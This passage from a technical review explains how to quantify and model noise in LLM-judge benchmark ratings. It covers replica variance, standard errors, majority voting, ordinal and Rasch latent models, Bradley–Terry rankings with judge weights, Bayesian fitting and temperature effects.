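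Mixing the two kinds of variation does little harm to the ranking of configurations, because both obscure ability in the same way. But an evaluator deciding whether to collect new answers or new ratings needs a separate figure for each kind.

### The error of a benchmark score

A short derivation shows what averaging does to the uncertainty of a candidate's score. Write rating k of the answer to item i as

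y_ik = μ + u_i + e_ik

The score μ is what the candidate would average over all the items the benchmark could have used. The term u_i is how far answer i lies above or below μ, whether because of the item's difficulty or the answer's quality, and it has variance s_u² across answers. The rater noise e_ik has variance s_e².

Averaging K replicas leaves u_i unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by K, if the replicas are independent. The mean rating of one answer therefore has variance s_u² + s_e²/K. Averaging over n independently chosen items divides this by n:

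Var(mean score) = s_u²/n + s_e²/(nK)

Take n = 100, s_u² = 1 and s_e² = 0.5. The standard error then falls as follows:

| K | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0150 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 0.0110 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.0105 | 0.102 |
| No limit | 0.0100 | 0.100 |

Five replicas shrink the standard error by 14%, and no number of replicas can bring it below 0.100. Adding items shrinks both terms.

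Patel and colleagues estimate that GIM's intervals would be about √5 (2.2) times wider with one epoch instead of five. The formula gives that factor only if s_u² is zero. In the example above, going from five ratings to one widens the interval by only 17%. GIM's error also includes variation from a configuration doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular problems, and more epochs don't reduce that part.

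*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same decomposition for evaluations in general. Miller's K counts fresh answers, so the second variance comes from regeneration, but the algebra is identical. In one example, answers are either right or wrong, and the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. This makes the variance between items 1/12 and the average variance within an item 1/6. Compared with one answer per item, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third, four by half, and even an unlimited number by only two-thirds.

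### One rating per item already shows the noise

When a benchmark has one rating per answer, the ordinary standard error, computed from the spread of ratings across items, already includes rater noise. Each rating contains its own noise, so the variance of the ratings is s_u² + s_e², or 1.5 in the example. The standard error is therefore √(1.5/100) = 0.122, which matches the value in the table for K = 1. Adding a separate allowance for rater noise would count that noise twice.

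With replicas, the same procedure uses each answer's mean rating. At K = 5, these means have a variance of 1 + 0.5/5 = 1.1, so the standard error is √(1.1/100) = 0.105.

Miller warns against pooling all the ratings as if they were independent. In the example, pooling would divide the total variance of 1.5 by 500 ratings and give a standard error of 0.055, about half the correct value. Five ratings of one answer share the same u_i, so they can't replace ratings of five different answers. Miller takes a similar approach to groups of related questions, such as several about one reading passage, and found that ignoring the groups can make standard errors three times too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, attributes that factor of three to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller's figure comes from questions that share a passage.

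Replicas let the analyst estimate the two variances separately. The average variance among replicas of the same answer estimates s_e². Subtracting s_e²/K from the variance of the answer means gives an estimate of s_u², here 1.1 − 0.1 = 1. With single ratings, the analyst sees only the sum of 1.5, which could equally come from s_u² = 0.2 and s_e² = 1.3. In that case, replicas could bring the standard error down to 0.045, compared with 0.100 when s_u² = 1.

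If the evaluator cares only about these 100 items, as when the benchmark is a published exam, the first term drops out and the standard error is √(0.5/100) = 0.071 for one rating per answer and 0.032 for five. The spread between repeated runs on the same items measures only this part of the error.

The estimate of s_e² is much more precise if the analyst keeps the ratings of each item. Publishing only the total score of each run discards most of the information about the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two ways to estimate the noise from five runs of 100 yes-or-no items. The first averages each run into a benchmark score and takes the variance of the five scores. The second takes the variance within each item and averages it over the items. In a simulation with random data, the first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second.

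### Comparing two candidates

A ranking depends on gaps between candidates, and replicas help more there. Two candidates that answer the same items tend to do well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones. Subtracting one candidate's score from the other's on each item removes this shared variation. Miller's formula for the variance of the gap between candidates A and B, adapted to replicas, is

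(s_u,A² + s_u,B² − 2 Cov(u_A, u_B) + s_e,A²/K + s_e,B²/K) / n

Suppose both candidates have the variances from the example and their u_i correlate at 0.8. The item part of the gap's variance is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. Rater noise doesn't cancel in the subtraction, because the judge rates each candidate's answer in a separate call, so the noise part is 1 at K = 1 and 0.2 at K = 5. Raising K from 1 to 5 therefore cuts the standard error of the gap from 0.118 to 0.077, or about 35%, compared with 14% for a single candidate's score.

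### When the average is enough

Averaging the repeated ratings first loses no information needed to compare abilities if every answer has the same number of ratings, the errors follow a normal distribution, and the noise has the same variance everywhere.

To see why, let m be the rating that an answer would get on average. Under normal noise, the likelihood of m depends on the ratings only through the sum of their squared distances from m, which splits into two parts:

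Σ_k (y_k − m)² = K(ȳ − m)² + Σ_k (y_k − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the K ratings. Only the first part contains m, so ȳ and K together are sufficient for m, meaning they keep all the information about m in the ratings.

Two answers rated 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 5, 1, 5, 3 both have a mean rating of 3. For the first answer, the sum of squared deviations from m is 0 at m = 3 and 5 at m = 4. For the second, it is 16 and 21. The difference is 5 in both cases, so both sets of ratings support m = 3 over m = 4 to the same degree.

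When every answer also has the same number of ratings, K, every mean contains the same amount of noise. A latent model then needs only the total s_u² + s_e²/K, which it can estimate directly from the spread of the means. Fitting the model to the individual ratings would give the same ability estimates and essentially the same uncertainty.

But the two sets of ratings also show that the third condition can easily fail. Their variances are 0 and 4, a difference that would be unlikely if the judge were equally noisy on both answers.

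### What the average loses

If the noise differs by answer, the first mean of 3 is clearly more reliable than the second. Its estimated standard error is zero, compared with 2/√5, or 0.89, for the second, although five identical ratings show only that the noise is probably small, not that it is zero. The second set of ratings may also reflect two distinct readings of the answer, one in which the judge identifies a serious error and one in which it doesn't, in which case the mean of 3 describes neither reading.

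Such differences are common, as the uneven flip rates in Yagubyan's study showed, but using the spread does not automatically improve an evaluation. Lail and Markham tested whether a high standard deviation among an answer's eight ratings predicts a wrong choice. It distinguished wrong choices from right ones about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used the spread of the smaller judge's ratings to decide how many ratings to request from GPT-5.4, accuracy on a small held-out test set was 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Averaging eight ratings from the smaller judge gave 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost.

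Wang and colleagues compared the mean of a judge's distribution with its mode, and also tried subtracting from the mean a penalty for ratings below it. In the example above, the penalty would lower the second answer's score from 3 to about 1.7 and leave the first at 3. On RewardBench, the penalty raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the shape of the distribution added little information beyond its mean on that benchmark.

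Unequal numbers of ratings cause a milder problem. In the earlier example, the variance is 1.1 for the mean of five ratings and 1.5 for a single rating, so the most precise estimate would give the single rating about a quarter less weight. In GIM, up to 13% of a configuration's attempts returned no answer, and Claude 4.7 Opus had only two epochs, but GIM's ability formula still gives a mean of two scores the same weight as a mean of five. An analyst who has stored only the means can't correct the weights without going back to the number of ratings behind each mean.

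The missing ratings can also differ from the rest. GIM's failures were most frequent at high reasoning effort, where long answers hit time and length limits. Counting them as zeros lowered GPT-5.4's raw mean at the highest effort level to 0.616, below its 0.620 at the next level down. Patel and colleagues treated them as missing instead, which put the highest effort level ahead. Treating failures as missing is fair if they are technical accidents, but it inflates the score of a model that fails mainly on problems it would have got wrong.

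Averaging also treats the steps of the scale as equal in size. Ratings of 4 and 4 have the same mean as ratings of 3 and 5. If a judge reserves 5 for outstanding answers, the step from 4 to 5 covers more quality than the step from 3 to 4, and the 3 and 5 should rank higher. If a 5 is only slightly better than a 4, the 4 and 4 should rank higher.

The median uses only the order of the ratings, so it avoids this assumption but discards even more information. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, takes the median of three different judges' scores, partly because scores of 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.67, which no judge gave. This is reasonable when one judge on the panel may score unlike the others, but if the three scores are repeated ratings from one judge, the mean is useful because it estimates how often that judge would accept the answer.

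At the end of a scale, averaging repeated ratings gives a biased score, however many ratings the evaluator collects. Suppose a judge's impression of an answer is equally likely to be one point too low, correct or one point too high, and the scale stops at 10. An answer that deserves a 9 gets 8, 9 or 10, with a mean of 9. One that deserves a 10 gets 9, 10 or 10, with a mean of 9.67. One that would deserve an 11 on a longer scale always gets a 10. The real gaps are one point each, but the means differ by only 0.67 and 0.33. The visible noise also shrinks to zero, so the most compressed ratings look the most reliable.

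GIM shows how the order of calculations matters when scores reach the floor or ceiling. The logit of a perfect score is infinite, so Patel and colleagues first squeeze the scores into the range from 0.001 to 0.999. For scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, averaging first gives 0.8, and a logit of 1.38. Taking the logit of each score and then averaging gives 4.14. Neither number is the correct one, but the second depends heavily on the squeeze. With a range from 0.01 to 0.99, it falls to 2.76, while the first barely moves, to 1.35. Averaging first is therefore safer for a model with normal errors on the logit scale, although it makes five scores of 0.8 indistinguishable from four scores of 1 and one of 0.

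### Majority votes

Evaluators often combine repeated pairwise verdicts by majority vote, which changes the quantity that the benchmark measures. Wang points out that averaging keeps the expected score the same, whereas majority voting shifts it.

Suppose a judge prefers a candidate's answer to the reference answer with probability 0.6 on every item. If its verdicts are averaged, the expected win rate is 60% for any number of verdicts per item, K. Under a majority vote, the expected win rate is 65% when K is three, 68% when K is five and close to 100% when K is very large. Two benchmarks that use majority votes with different values of K would therefore report different win rates for the same candidate and judge.

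Using the majority vote instead of the average can also change the ranking. Suppose a second candidate wins with certainty on 70% of the items and with probability 0.1 on the rest. Its average is 73%, which beats the first candidate's 60%. Under majority vote with many verdicts per item, it scores 70% and the first candidate scores nearly 100%.

Which result is right depends on why the judge's ratings vary. If each item has a true answer, such as whether a calculation is correct, and the noise only obscures it, the majority rating is a sensible guess at that answer. If a 60% preference reflects a narrow advantage and a 100% preference a wide one, a majority vote discards that difference.

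A majority can also take many verdicts to stabilize. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 in 86.6% of cases. According to the abstract, 15 trials are enough for 95% agreement on unstable tasks, but in the detailed results 15 trials reached only 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared voting rules on judge scores from reworded instructions, which vary more than replicas do. Across three datasets, the average score had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.55 with human scores, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for the most frequent score. Accepting a score only if more than half of the ratings agreed on it gave the highest correlations, 0.55 to 0.63, but this rule drops answers with no such majority. Keeping those answers and using their average rating gave correlations of 0.51 to 0.61, which on two of the three datasets were lower than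 those from averaging the ratings for every answer.

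## Latent models fitted to every rating

A latent model can treat the K ratings of an answer as K separate observations. It estimates the candidates' abilities and the rater noise together, using the differences among the ratings to estimate the noise. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose a noise level beforehand, or average the ratings and lose the information about noise.

### A linear model, one term at a time

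Let y_mijk be the rating that judge j gives to candidate m's answer to item i in replica k. The model starts from μ, the average rating over the whole benchmark, and adds the candidate's ability θ_m. Some items lower everyone's ratings, so it subtracts a difficulty b_i, and it subtracts a severity λ_j because some judges are stricter than others. A candidate may still do better or worse on one item than these terms predict, and the answer effect u_mi captures that. (In the previous section, u also included the item's difficulty.) The replica noise e_mijk is whatever changes when the same judge rates the same answer again:

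y_mijk = μ + θ_m − b_i − λ_j + u_mi + e_mijk

Both u and e follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variances s_u² and s_e².

Suppose μ is 7, the ability 0.6, the difficulty 0.5, the severity 0.3 and the answer effect 0.4. The expected rating is 7 + 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 7.2. Five replicas of 7, 7, 8, 7 and 7 miss it by −0.2 or 0.8, and these misses are the only part of the formula that a new replica renews. A hundred replicas would pin down the 7.2 almost exactly without showing how it splits into ability, difficulty, severity and answer effect. That split has to come from other comparisons:

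| Term | What it absorbs | What separates it from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| θ_m, ability | A candidate's general level | Candidates that answer the same items |
| b_i, difficulty | Low ratings for every candidate on one item | Several candidates per item |
| λ_j, severity | A judge's general strictness | Judges that rate the same answers |
| u_mi, answer effect | How far one answer departs from what ability and difficulty predict | Several items per candidate, and replicas |
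| e_mijk, replica noise | Changes between ratings of one answer by one judge | At least two replicas |

With a single judge, the judge's severity merges into μ, and any fixed misreading of an answer merges into u_mi. With several judges, the analyst should add a term v_mij for how judge j reads each answer. Otherwise a stable disagreement between two judges ends up in e_mijk and looks like rater noise. With only one answer per item, u_mi also combines the candidate's ability on that item with luck, and the analyst needs regenerated answers to separate the two.

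Even a complete data set does not determine the parameters uniquely, because adding one point to every ability and every difficulty changes no expected rating. The analyst therefore requires abilities, difficulties and severities each to average zero, so that an ability of 0.6 means 0.6 points above the average candidate. The answer effects raise the same problem, because a candidate whose answers all had u = 0.5 would be indistinguishable from one with an ability half a point higher. Centring the distribution of u on zero assigns the shared half point to ability.

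No constraint can fix a badly connected design. If judge 1 rates only candidate A and gives an average of 8, and judge 2 rates only candidate B and gives an average of 7, then A may be a point better or judge 2 may be a point stricter. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the judges to rate some of the same answers.

When one judge rates everything, its severity has no effect on the order of the candidates. In GIM, the benchmark with five judges, Patel and colleagues re-estimated the abilities of all 53 configurations using one judge at a time, after subtracting that judge's leniency. No configuration moved more than three places from its rank under the full panel. The subtraction puts the abilities on the published scale, but the order is stable because the judges agree about which configurations are better.

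Messing fitted a linear model of this kind to every replica in a set of safety ratings, with eight replicas for each combination of answer, wording, temperature and judge. It is a mixed model, with fixed effects, which are estimated one by one, and random effects, which share a distribution. Judges and temperatures are fixed because an evaluator picks them on purpose, while answers and wordings are random because others could have been used instead. The model splits the error into a cell error, which is the same in all eight replicas of a combination, and a replicate error, which changes with each replica. With only one rating per combination, the two errors could not be separated.

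The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety rating, and disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for 16.7%. Replicate error was large for a single rating but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average, which covers thousands of ratings. Messing wanted to measure how precise that average was, so the statistical model has no ability term. Ranking the four candidate models would require two more terms, one for the candidate and one for the prompt that each set of four answers shares.

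### Categories instead of points

Normal noise around a score of 7.2 can produce a rating of 7.43, and around the higher score of an excellent answer it can produce 10.6. A judge restricted to whole numbers from 1 to 10 can't give either rating. The normal model also can't represent noise that shrinks near the top of the scale.

An ordinal likelihood keeps the terms of the linear model but applies them to a hidden scale. Collect the terms that describe one answer as seen by one judge into a single number:

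η_mij = θ_m − b_i − λ_j + u_mi

The judge's momentary impression is η plus random noise, and the rating is the interval into which that impression falls. Cutpoints τ_1 < τ_2 < … separate the intervals. If the noise has a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal one with slightly heavier tails, the probability of a rating of c or lower is

P(y ≤ c) = σ(τ_c − η), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

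Statisticians call this the cumulative-logit or ordered-logit model. The probability of a rating of exactly c is the difference between neighbouring cumulative probabilities, σ(τ_c − η) − σ(τ_(c−1) − η). The model omits the average μ because shifting all the cutpoints together has the same effect.

The replica noise no longer has its own variance parameter. The logistic distribution has a fixed standard deviation of about 1.81, so the model measures everything else relative to the noise. If a higher temperature doubles the scatter of a judge's impressions, the fitted abilities halve even though the candidates have not changed. The sizes of abilities can therefore be compared only when the judge settings are the same.

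The model now represents rater noise and the unevenness of the scale separately. *Skewed Score*, by Dubois and colleagues, uses the ordered logit and points out that the distances between fitted cutpoints show whether the steps of a scale are equal. If τ_8 and τ_9 are far apart, a judge gives a 9 to a wide range of quality, and a step from 9 to 10 reflects a larger difference in quality than one point suggests.

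Opinions differ on how much the normal approximation matters. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordered categories as equally spaced numbers can reverse estimated effects, and that more data cannot fix this. Messing refitted the variance model for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with a likelihood suited to right-or-wrong answers, and items remained by far the largest source of variance. The approximation is probably safe for roughly dividing variance among sources, but it is riskier for ranking strong candidates whose ratings cluster at 9 and 10.

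The graded response model, an older relative from educational testing, adds a discrimination α:

P(y ≥ c) = σ(α(q − β_c))

Here q is the answer's quality and β_c is the threshold for a rating of at least c. With α = 1, this is the cumulative-logit formula in different notation. With a larger α, a small change in quality shifts the ratings more, which is equivalent to less noise.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted this model to seven judges. They ran every judge at T = 0, where replicas would have been nearly identical, and varied the instructions instead. Each answer got one rating under the original wording and one under each of three lightly edited versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. All four ratings share the answer's quality q, but each wording has its own α and thresholds.

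True replicas would need a simpler model, because α and β should not differ between K ratings made under the same instructions. Choi and colleagues use four wordings of the instructions, so their design measures sensitivity to wording. Their reliability index divides the variance of the estimated qualities by that variance plus the average remaining uncertainty, and they accept values above 0.7. A judge that misreads an answer in the same way under all four wordings can easily pass this threshold.

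Choi and colleagues also note that a judge told to use a scale from 1 to 5 may give only 3, 4 and 5. Its ratings then determine two thresholds instead of four, so comparing its thresholds with another judge's is misleading. They therefore compare judges by the qualities their ratings imply.

### Five ratings of one answer

Suppose a judge rates an answer 3, 4, 4, 5 and 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, and the cutpoints are −3, −1, 1 and 3. At η = 2, the probability of a 3 or lower is σ(1 − 2) = 0.269 and the probability of a 2 or lower is σ(−1 − 2) = 0.047, so the probability of exactly 3 is 0.222. The same calculation gives 0.462 for a 4 and 0.269 for a 5.

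Once η is fixed, the replicas are independent draws, so each contributes one factor:

0.222 × 0.462 × 0.462 × 0.269 × 0.462 = 0.0059

The table shows the same calculation for other values of η. The last two columns give posterior probabilities, assuming that η can take only these five values and that all five are equally plausible beforehand.

| η | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Likelihood of 3, 4, 4, 5, 4 | Posterior after all five | Posterior after a single 4 |
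|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | 0.222 | 0.047 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.119 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.462 | 0.269 | 0.0059 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.381 | 0.500 | 0.0028 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.222 | 0.731 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The mean of the five ratings is 4. Entering that mean as a single rating gives the posterior in the last column, which is much too wide. Entering all five ratings, each with its own likelihood factor, concentrates the posterior around 2.

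The order of the factors doesn't matter, so the analyst can group them by category. If n_c is the number of replicas with rating c, then

Π_k P(y_k | η) = Π_c P(c | η)^(n_c)

Here the right-hand side is P(3) × P(4)³ × P(5). Software that takes counts as input multiplies this by 20, the number of possible orders of the ratings. That factor does not depend on η, so the posterior is unchanged. A benchmark with ten candidates, 500 items and ten replicas can therefore be fitted to 5,000 sets of counts instead of 50,000 ratings, with the same result.

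Counts lose the order in which the ratings were made. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three judges each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals 200 times. Each time, the judge worked through all 30 in one conversation, in a new random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection but 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The study's model of the 6,000 verdicts per judge therefore includes a term for the previous verdict and an intercept for each conversation. Rating each answer in a separate call avoids the effect of the previous verdict, and counts are then enough.

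In the full model, the analyst does not know u_mi and has to average over its possible values. For one answer rated by one judge, the likelihood is

L_mi = ∫ [Π_k P(y_k | θ_m − b_i − λ_j + u)] f(u) du

where f is the normal distribution with variance s_u². The product over replicas stands inside the integral, so all K ratings share a single draw of u. A model without u_mi would count five replicas as if they were ratings of five different answers. With several judges, the product inside the integral also runs over them. Multiplying L_mi over all candidates and items gives the likelihood of the whole benchmark.

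### The many-facet Rasch form

The many-facet Rasch model compares each category with the next one up:

log[P(y = c + 1) / P(y = c)] = θ_m − b_i − λ_j − τ_c

Each source of systematic differences, such as candidates, items and judges, is a facet with its own term. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* proposes using this model for benchmark scores, so that a candidate does not rise in the ranking because a lenient judge rated it. The paper's text places the thresholds on a cumulative-logit scale, but its formula is the adjacent-category one above. The two forms usually fit about equally well, but their thresholds mean different things, so they are not interchangeable.

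In the adjacent-category form, the thresholds need not increase. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to hate speech labels, uses their order to check whether the response categories work as intended. If τ_3 is higher than τ_4, there is no level of quality at which a 4 is the most likely rating, and the scale may have one category too many. *Rating the Raters* also explains that in the Rasch tradition, unusually, the data have to fit the model, and misfit is a reason to repair the instrument. Users of the graded response model would more often add a parameter.

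In the Rasch form, the probability of a rating c is proportional to e^(cη) times a factor that contains only thresholds, where η again stands for the terms that describe the answer and the judge. When K such probabilities are multiplied, the ratings combine with η only through their sum. If the thresholds are known, the sum and K therefore contain all the information about η, and averaging the ratings loses none of it as long as K is kept. Ratings of 3, 4, 4, 5, 4 and of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 both add up to 20, so they give the same posterior. In the cumulative model the posteriors differ slightly, with a probability for η = 2 of 0.50 for the first set and 0.55 for the second.

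The mean is thus a good summary of an answer's position, provided the analyst also passes K to the model. The individual replicas still help estimate the thresholds, because they show how often a judge strays from its usual rating. A judge rarely strays when the thresholds lie far apart, and storing only the means discards the evidence of how often it does.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries on four criteria by 17 open-weight judges. The judges ran at T = 0 and rated each summary once per criterion. After the model had accounted for quality, severity and criterion, the root-mean-square difference between the ratings and its predictions was still 0.83 points on the five-point scale. The judges' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37 with those of human raters, but the sizes of the prediction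 errors on individual summaries and criteria correlated at only 0.09, which suggests that humans and judges have difficulty with different cases.

Without replicas, such a miss may mean that the judge would consistently give the summary that unusual rating, or that it could easily have given a different one. *LLM Judges as Raters* makes it possible to investigate this for essays, because it collected several ratings of each essay from each judge and published all 110,571 judge calls.

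### Pairwise verdicts

For judges that compare two answers, the standard model is Bradley–Terry. The probability that candidate A beats candidate B depends on the difference between their abilities:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B)

In a pairwise comparison, item difficulty cancels because both candidates face the same item, and a judge's severity cancels because it applies equally to both answers. Judges can still differ in how strongly they respond to the ability gap between the candidates. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies this gap by a discrimination parameter γ_j for each judge. For an ability gap of 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the stronger candidate with probability 0.88, and a judge with γ = 0.5 does so with probability 0.62.

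A version for replicas also needs an effect for the particular pair of answers and one for their order on the page:

logit P(A beats B) = γ_j(θ_A − θ_B + d_i) + π_j x

The logit is the inverse of σ. The term d_i plays the same role as u_mi, and x is +1 if A's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. If A wins w of K verdicts in the same order, the K verdicts contribute p^w (1 − p)^(K−w) to the likelihood. Verdicts in the other order have a different p, so they need a separate count. Ties can form a middle category in an ordinal likelihood. Xu and colleagues instead count each tie as half a win for each side, and their rankings changed little when they left ties out.

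Doubling every γ_j and halving every ability gives the same probabilities, so Xu and colleagues require the abilities to sum to zero and the logarithms of the γ_j to sum to zero. In one pool of eight judges, estimates of γ_j ranged from 0.05 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1, whose verdicts were almost unrelated to the fitted ranking, to 3.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. A judge with a high γ_j follows the common ranking closely but may still be wrong.

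Weighting judges this way brought the ranking of 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, closer to the human ranking. The rank correlation rose from 0.970 to 0.996, and GPT-4 moved from third place to first. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 0.725, with intervals about 0.43 wide, so the data don't show which was better.

Xu and colleagues also report that weighting makes the intervals 5.4% narrower on these data. That comparison is misleading because the two fits use different units. The weighted scores run from −0.58 to 0.73 and the unweighted ones from −0.82 to 1.11. Relative to these ranges, the weighted intervals are wider, with an average interval covering 20% of the range (0.264 out of 1.31) compared with 14% in the unweighted fit (0.278 out of 1.93). The wider intervals may well represent the uncertainty more accurately. In simulations with unequal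 judges, the weighted intervals contained the true score close to the intended 95% of the time, while the unweighted ones contained it less and less often as the number of comparisons grew.

A single γ_j can't describe a judge that prefers different candidates from the rest of the panel. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add judge-specific preferences to the common ranking. In their example, a coding expert has a 0.62 probability of preferring answer A, which is terse but correct, to answer B, which is polished but has a fatal bug. Two general-purpose judges respond only to the polish, and each prefers A with probability 0.15. The pooled probability is (0.62 + 0.15 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.31. More comparisons increase the pooled model's confidence that B is better, whereas the extended model reports the consensus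 and the expert's dissent separately.

The extra terms raised the share of held-out verdicts predicted correctly from 58% to 65% on Chatbot Arena data and from 70% to 76% on MT-Bench. On a data set collected by Xu and colleagues, the gain was only one percentage point. When Yu and colleagues added a large number of verdicts from one biased source to that data set, all three models they compared produced rankings negatively correlated with the original ones.

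### Priors, pooling and simulation

A benchmark with 500 items and ten candidates has 5,000 answer effects, each resting on a handful of ratings. Estimating each one in isolation would mistake much of the noise for quality. Partial pooling avoids this by estimating the spread of all the answer effects together and pulling each one towards zero. In the linear model, the estimate keeps this fraction of the deviation that the ratings show:

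s_u² / (s_u² + s_e²/K)

If s_u² = 1 and s_e² = 0.5, an answer with a single rating one point higher than ability, difficulty and severity predict has an estimated effect of 0.67. If it has five ratings that average one point higher, the estimate is 0.91. The model gives more weight to the five ratings, by an amount estimated from the scatter of all the replicas.

Judges' severities can share a distribution in the same way. Dubois and colleagues draw the severities of human graders from one distribution and those of language models from another, which helps when some graders have given few ratings. But a panel of three judges gives hardly any information about how much severity varies among judges in general, so the results depend strongly on the prior for that variation.

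Bayesian fitting requires a prior for every top-level parameter. Dubois and colleagues use normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for most effects on the logit scale. For a scale from 1 to 10, they place the lowest cutpoint close to −4 and expect gaps of about 0.9 between neighbours, so the nine cutpoints extend to a little above 3. These priors keep the cutpoints in order but allow the data to determine the spacing. Their open-source package, HiBayES, fits this and the paper's other models.

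The posterior of such a model has no simple formula, so programs draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts with arbitrary parameter values and repeatedly proposes new ones. It accepts or rejects each proposal by a rule that makes it visit every region, in the long run, in proportion to the region's posterior probability. Choi and colleagues use the No-U-Turn Sampler, which follows the slope of the posterior to make longer moves. Several chains started from different points should end up in the same region. Each retained draw contains a value for every ability, severity and noise level, and sorting the abilities gives one possible ranking.

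Faster methods are common. Xu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues maximize the likelihood and derive intervals from the likelihood's curvature near the maximum. Messing uses restricted maximum likelihood, which estimates the variance components after allowing for the fixed effects. These methods work well with plenty of data, but the usual intervals treat the estimated variances as exact.

Replicas let the analyst check the fitted model. For each posterior draw, the analyst simulates K new ratings of every answer and compares them with the real ones. Useful quantities to compare are the share of answers with K identical ratings, the average spread within an answer, and the share of answers at the top of the scale. In the worked example with η = 2, five ratings would all agree about 2% of the time. If a judge gave half of the answers five identical ratings, as happened at T = 0.5 in *Detecting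 and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, simulations from a model with those cutpoints would differ greatly from the data.

Wider gaps between the cutpoints may be enough to fix this. If the cutpoints lie 8 units apart instead of 2, an answer in the middle of an interval gets its usual rating with probability 0.96, and five ratings agree 83% of the time. An answer exactly on a cutpoint gets either of two ratings with equal probability, and five ratings agree only 6% of the time. An ordinal model can thus produce very different flip rates with the same noise for every answer, depending on how close each answer is to a cutpoint. A linear model would need a different variance for each answer to do the same.

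Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* that the ordinal form suits language models. They fitted an ordered logit to the rating distributions of six judges, and the fitted category probabilities differed from the judges' own by less than 0.04 on average.

Cross-validation needs more care than simulation when answers have repeated ratings. Dubois and colleagues compare models by how well they predict ratings left out of the fit. If the analyst leaves out one rating of an answer and keeps the other four, almost any model with an answer effect will predict the missing rating well. Leaving out all the ratings of an answer or an item is a fairer test of whether a model describes the benchmark.

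### Noise that varies, and temperature

If the simulations still fail, the analyst can let the noise differ between judges by dividing by a scale s_j:

P(y ≤ c) = σ((τ_c − η)/s_j)

One judge's scale has to be fixed at 1, because otherwise doubling every scale, cutpoint and effect together would leave the model's fit unchanged. A judge with s_j = 2 scatters its ratings twice as widely on the hidden scale as that judge, so each rating counts for less. Judges may also need their own cutpoints, for example if one almost never gives a 10.

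Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, give each judge its own error variance but fit the model to the probabilities that judges assign to each verdict, which already average over the sampling of the verdict itself. Their error term is therefore the part of a judge's preference that item, judge and test condition do not explain, rather than rater noise. They also estimate the error variances only after fitting everything else with equal weights, so an erratic judge influences the consensus as much as a steady one.

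The noise can also differ between kinds of answers. In Messing's safety data, the variance among replicas ranged from 0.001 for specialized advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. Estimating a separate variance for each answer is harder, because a standard deviation from five replicas is typically off by about a third. The variances therefore need partial pooling too, usually by modeling their logarithms as draws from a common normal distribution.

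Estimating a separate rating variance for each answer gives less weight to answers with noisier ratings. Suppose an answer to one item is rated 3 five times, and an answer to another is rated 1, 5, 1, 5 and 3. Their rating variances are 0 and 4. With s_u² = 1, their means have total variances of 1 and 1 + 4/5 = 1.8, so the second answer gets 0.56 times the weight of the first. This weighting makes the ability estimate more precise if the noise is unrelated to quality. If ratings vary most for answers with subtle errors, however, the model gives less weight to the items on which a candidate tends to fail and overestimates the candidate's ability. Comparing the ranking with one from an equal-weight fit shows whether it depends on the weighting.

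Temperature needs a place in the model only if the ratings come from more than one setting. For a judge that writes nothing but the number, the Rasch form has an exact solution. By the power rule, a temperature of T multiplies every log-ratio of two probabilities by 1/T:

log[P(y = c + 1) / P(y = c)] = (η − τ_c)/T

For answer A in the earlier example, the log-ratio of the probability of a 4 to that of a 3 is 0.92 at T = 1 (0.5 against 0.2) and 1.83 at T = 0.5 (0.658 against 0.105). The same η and thresholds apply at both temperatures, so an analyst can fit all the ratings together even though their means differ.

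The same argument applies to a pairwise judge that outputs only its verdict. Halving the temperature doubles the judge's discrimination γ_j, so differences in discrimination between judges run at different temperatures partly reflect those temperatures.

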